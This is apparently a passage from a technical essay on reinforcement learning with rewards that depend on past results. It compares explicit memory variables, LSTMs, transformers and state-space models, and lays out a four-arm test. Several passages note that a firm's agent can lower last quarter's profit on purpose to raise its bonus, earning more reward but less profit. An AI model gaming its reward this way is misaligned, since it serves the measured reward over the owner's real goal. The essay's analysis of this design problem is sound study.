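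The comparison between architectures is also limited because all of them shared the same settings within each task, which may have suited some better than others. Training on the path also cut 128-step episodes into 64-step segments. The researchers varied the size of the exploration bonus tenfold for the GRU and found no setting that helped it much, but they did not report the same check for the LSTM.

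Most tasks in both studies hide part of the environment, which is a different problem from a bonus that depends on past profit. The invisible path determines where the agent ends up after each step, whereas last quarter's profit changes only the reward. The symbol, cue and sequence tasks are more like the bonus problem, since the reward for a choice depends on something the agent saw earlier. But in those tasks the environment randomly picks what the agent must remember, while the firm's agent produces last quarter's profit itself and can lower it on purpose.

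### LSTMs, transformers and state-space models

A transformer keeps a record of each past step and learns which records to consult. This works very well for language, but the LSTM and GRU have held up better in reinforcement learning than in most other fields. In *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (2025), an LSTM performed best and trained fastest, while a transformer and Mamba came close but took longer. The paper notes that more tuning might have helped the alternatives. In *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025), replacing a GRU with a transformer or a state-space model reduced performance in tests on a simulated walking robot whose observations flickered.

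*Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the transformer's modest record in this field to its lack of a recurrent state and to the amount of computation it needs, which grows with the square of the sequence length. *RLBenchNet* (2025) is more favourable to transformers. It reports that they are strongest in complex tasks over long periods, that recurrent networks are reliable for short-term memory, and that Mamba is a good compromise between performance and computation.

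Performance can also change when an agent runs for longer than its training episodes. In *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 500-step tasks and ran two of the tasks for 4,000 steps. Agents whose memory grew with the history, including a full-history transformer, got worse in the long runs. The researchers' method, which attends to up to 32 recent steps and rewrites a short summary of everything earlier, kept its performance and finished ahead of all the alternatives, including a GRU. It needs about 250 kilobytes per agent, while the transformer's memory grows by 6 kilobytes per step and reaches about 24 megabytes after 4,000 steps. The researchers trained each agent only three times. For a bonus scheme that will run for years, a designer should test well beyond the training length, whichever network the agent uses.

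Sometimes the recurrent part needs no training at all. Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, froze recurrent networks at their random starting weights and trained only the layers around them. These agents recalled information over hundreds of steps and matched fully trained ones on many tasks, with modest losses on a few. One version, with a frozen GRU, trained only 30% of its parameters. The researchers also cite earlier work in which frozen networks failed at counting, a bad sign for bonuses based on running totals. One of the networks they froze updates its memory linearly:

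$$h_t = \Lambda h_{t-1} + B o_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} \Lambda^k B\, o_{t-k}$$

Here $o_t$ is the observation, $B$ is a fixed matrix, and $\Lambda$ multiplies each memory entry by a fixed number with absolute value below 1. The contribution of an observation from $k$ steps ago therefore shrinks as $\Lambda^k$, as it would in an LSTM with a fixed forget gate below 1, so the network will eventually lose an all-time peak.

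When an LSTM does poorly, changing how the agent is trained may help more than changing its memory. *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL* (2026) tested LSTM and GRU policies with failing thrusters. In one severe setting they scored between 1.9% and 4.0%, no better than a memoryless policy's 4.8%. A memoryless policy trained with a better-informed critic scored 66.4%. The critic is needed only during training, so it can use information that the finished agent will not have.

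### The missing direct test

No published experiment appears to compare an explicit memory variable with an LSTM policy on a bonus that depends on the agent's own past results, though several come close.

Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) tested history-dependent rewards with known rules in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*. In their full task, a measured quantity had to rise above 3 and later fall below −3, returning to between −2 and 2 within 30 steps each time and never leaving the range from −6 to 6. Their agents observed the state of a reward machine, including its timers. The baselines received the history in other ways, including through an LSTM and stacked observations. Over five runs per method, the reward-machine agents learned faster and satisfied the long-term requirements more often. But the baselines used a different reward, a score for how comfortably the agent met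 the requirements, so the gain cannot all be credited to the explicit memory.

*Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a reward that depends on the past because it encourages an agent to act consistently with its earlier actions. Memory made almost no difference on a task of spinning an object with a robot finger, where agents scored 985 without past observations as input and 986 with them. In Early and colleagues' tasks, however, agents with the true rewards but no memory did poorly. Neither experiment compared an explicit memory variable with an LSTM policy, nor did Nägele and colleagues in their work on objectives such as top speed and the Sharpe ratio.

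Rewards based on past results are nevertheless in regular use. *Semantic State Abstraction Interfaces for LLM-Augmented Portfolio Decisions* (2026) describes a trading agent whose reward includes the penalty

$$0.1 \times \max\left(0,\ \frac{W_{\text{peak}} - W_t}{W_{\text{peak}}}\right)^2$$

where $W_t$ is the portfolio's value and $W_{\text{peak}}$ its highest value so far. A portfolio worth 108 incurs a penalty of 0.001 if its peak was 120, and none if 108 is the peak. *PPO-HRAP* (2026) uses a related penalty, which applies when the portfolio falls further below its peak. Either reward would suit a direct test, because the missing memory is a single number.

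### Three questions for the designer

In the absence of such a test, three questions can guide the choice.

The designer should first ask whether the reward rule is known. If a program calculates the reward, the rule is nearly always known, and the program already stores the memory variable. The trading program has to store the running peak to calculate its penalty, so showing the peak to the agent takes one extra input. If the rule is unknown, the designer has to learn a machine from data or use a recurrent network, either as a reward model or in the policy.

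A known rule helps the agent only if the inputs to its memory variable will be available after deployment. In *PPO-HRAP*, the program keeps tracking the portfolio and logging rewards after training, so the peak remains available. If the firm's bonus depended on complaints that only the owner sees, those complaints would not be available to the agent. Vamplew and Foale point out that a variable that adds up past rewards also needs those rewards after deployment. When the inputs exist only in training, the designer can feed them to the critic and give the policy an LSTM that uses only what it will observe after deployment.

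The last question is whether the memory is small. Last quarter's profit, a running peak and a deadline each take one number. A table works only if the memory has few possible combinations of values, but a neural network can handle more. Tracking separate coffee orders from ten people takes a state machine with 1,024 states, but a network can receive the same information as ten inputs, each 0 or 1. If the rule requires a long list of past values, as an exact median does, an LSTM may learn a shorter summary that is good enough.

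If all three answers are yes, the explicit variable is the better starting point. An LSTM is worth adding if the agent also can't observe something that matters, such as customers' moods. The agent should still receive the explicit variable, since the LSTM would otherwise have to learn to track it as well.

| Method | Main cost | Guarantee | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | None | None in general if the reward depends on history | The agent treats different situations as the same |
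| Memory variable or known machine | Someone must know the rule and keep the variable up to date | With a table, Q-learning finds the best policy under its usual conditions | The variable is incomplete, resets at the wrong time or is unavailable after deployment |
| Learned machine | Varied data, search time and often event detectors | Some methods find the right machine in the limit, under strict conditions | The machine fits recorded episodes but not new ones |
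| LSTM policy | More training and tuning | None of finding the best policy; Kar and colleagues prove only that the gradient shrinks, for a related method | The memory never forms, fades, or has no effect on the policy |
| Transformer with full history | Storage and computing time that grow with the history | None of finding the best policy | Performance drops in runs longer than training |
| LSTM plus memory variable | The costs of both | None of finding the best policy, but the known information is always there | Extra training brings no gain if the variable was already enough |

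### A fair test with four arms

A designer with enough computing time can settle the question for a particular reward by training four kinds of agent. For the firm, we already know roughly how well these agents should perform.

| Agent | Input | Average reward per quarter | Average profit per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | Current state | 3 to 3.45 | 3 to 2.4 |
| Augmented | Current state and last profit | 4.5 | 2 |
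| LSTM | Observations and past actions | 4.5 if training succeeds | 2 |
| LSTM plus augmentation | All of these | 4.5 | 2 |

If the memoryless agent does as well as the augmented one, the dependence on history makes no practical difference and the memoryless agent is enough. If the LSTM does worse than the augmented agent, the likely cause is training, since the LSTM could have computed last quarter's profit from its inputs. The designer can then check exploration, segment length and the critic. If the LSTM with augmentation clearly beats the augmented agent, the history contains useful information that the memory variable leaves out.

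The agents should share a learning algorithm, a training budget and a method of exploration. For the firm, the previous action is the missing memory, so it must be an input to the LSTM but not to the memoryless agent. In the augmented arms, both the policy and the critic need the memory variable. This version of the task is very easy for an LSTM, which has to look back only one quarter. A bonus for beating the same quarter last year would be a harder test, because the LSTM would have to keep four results in order.

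Equal tuning means trying the same number of settings for each kind of agent, not giving them all the same settings. The designer should choose the best settings on one set of runs and report results from new runs. If 30 settings are equally good and their results vary only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the best will still look about 0.4 better than the average.

The number of runs matters for the same reason. With a standard deviation of 0.2 within each arm, a difference between two arms must be about 0.19 to be statistically significant at the 5% level with ten runs each, and about 0.29 with five. Showing every run also helps. On the cue task of Malegaonkar and colleagues, GatedDeltaNet's ten runs without an exploration bonus had success rates from 52% to 99%, and few were close to the 76% average.

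Every run should log the result the owner cares about as well as the reward, because the firm's three agents with memory would earn more reward but less profit than the others.
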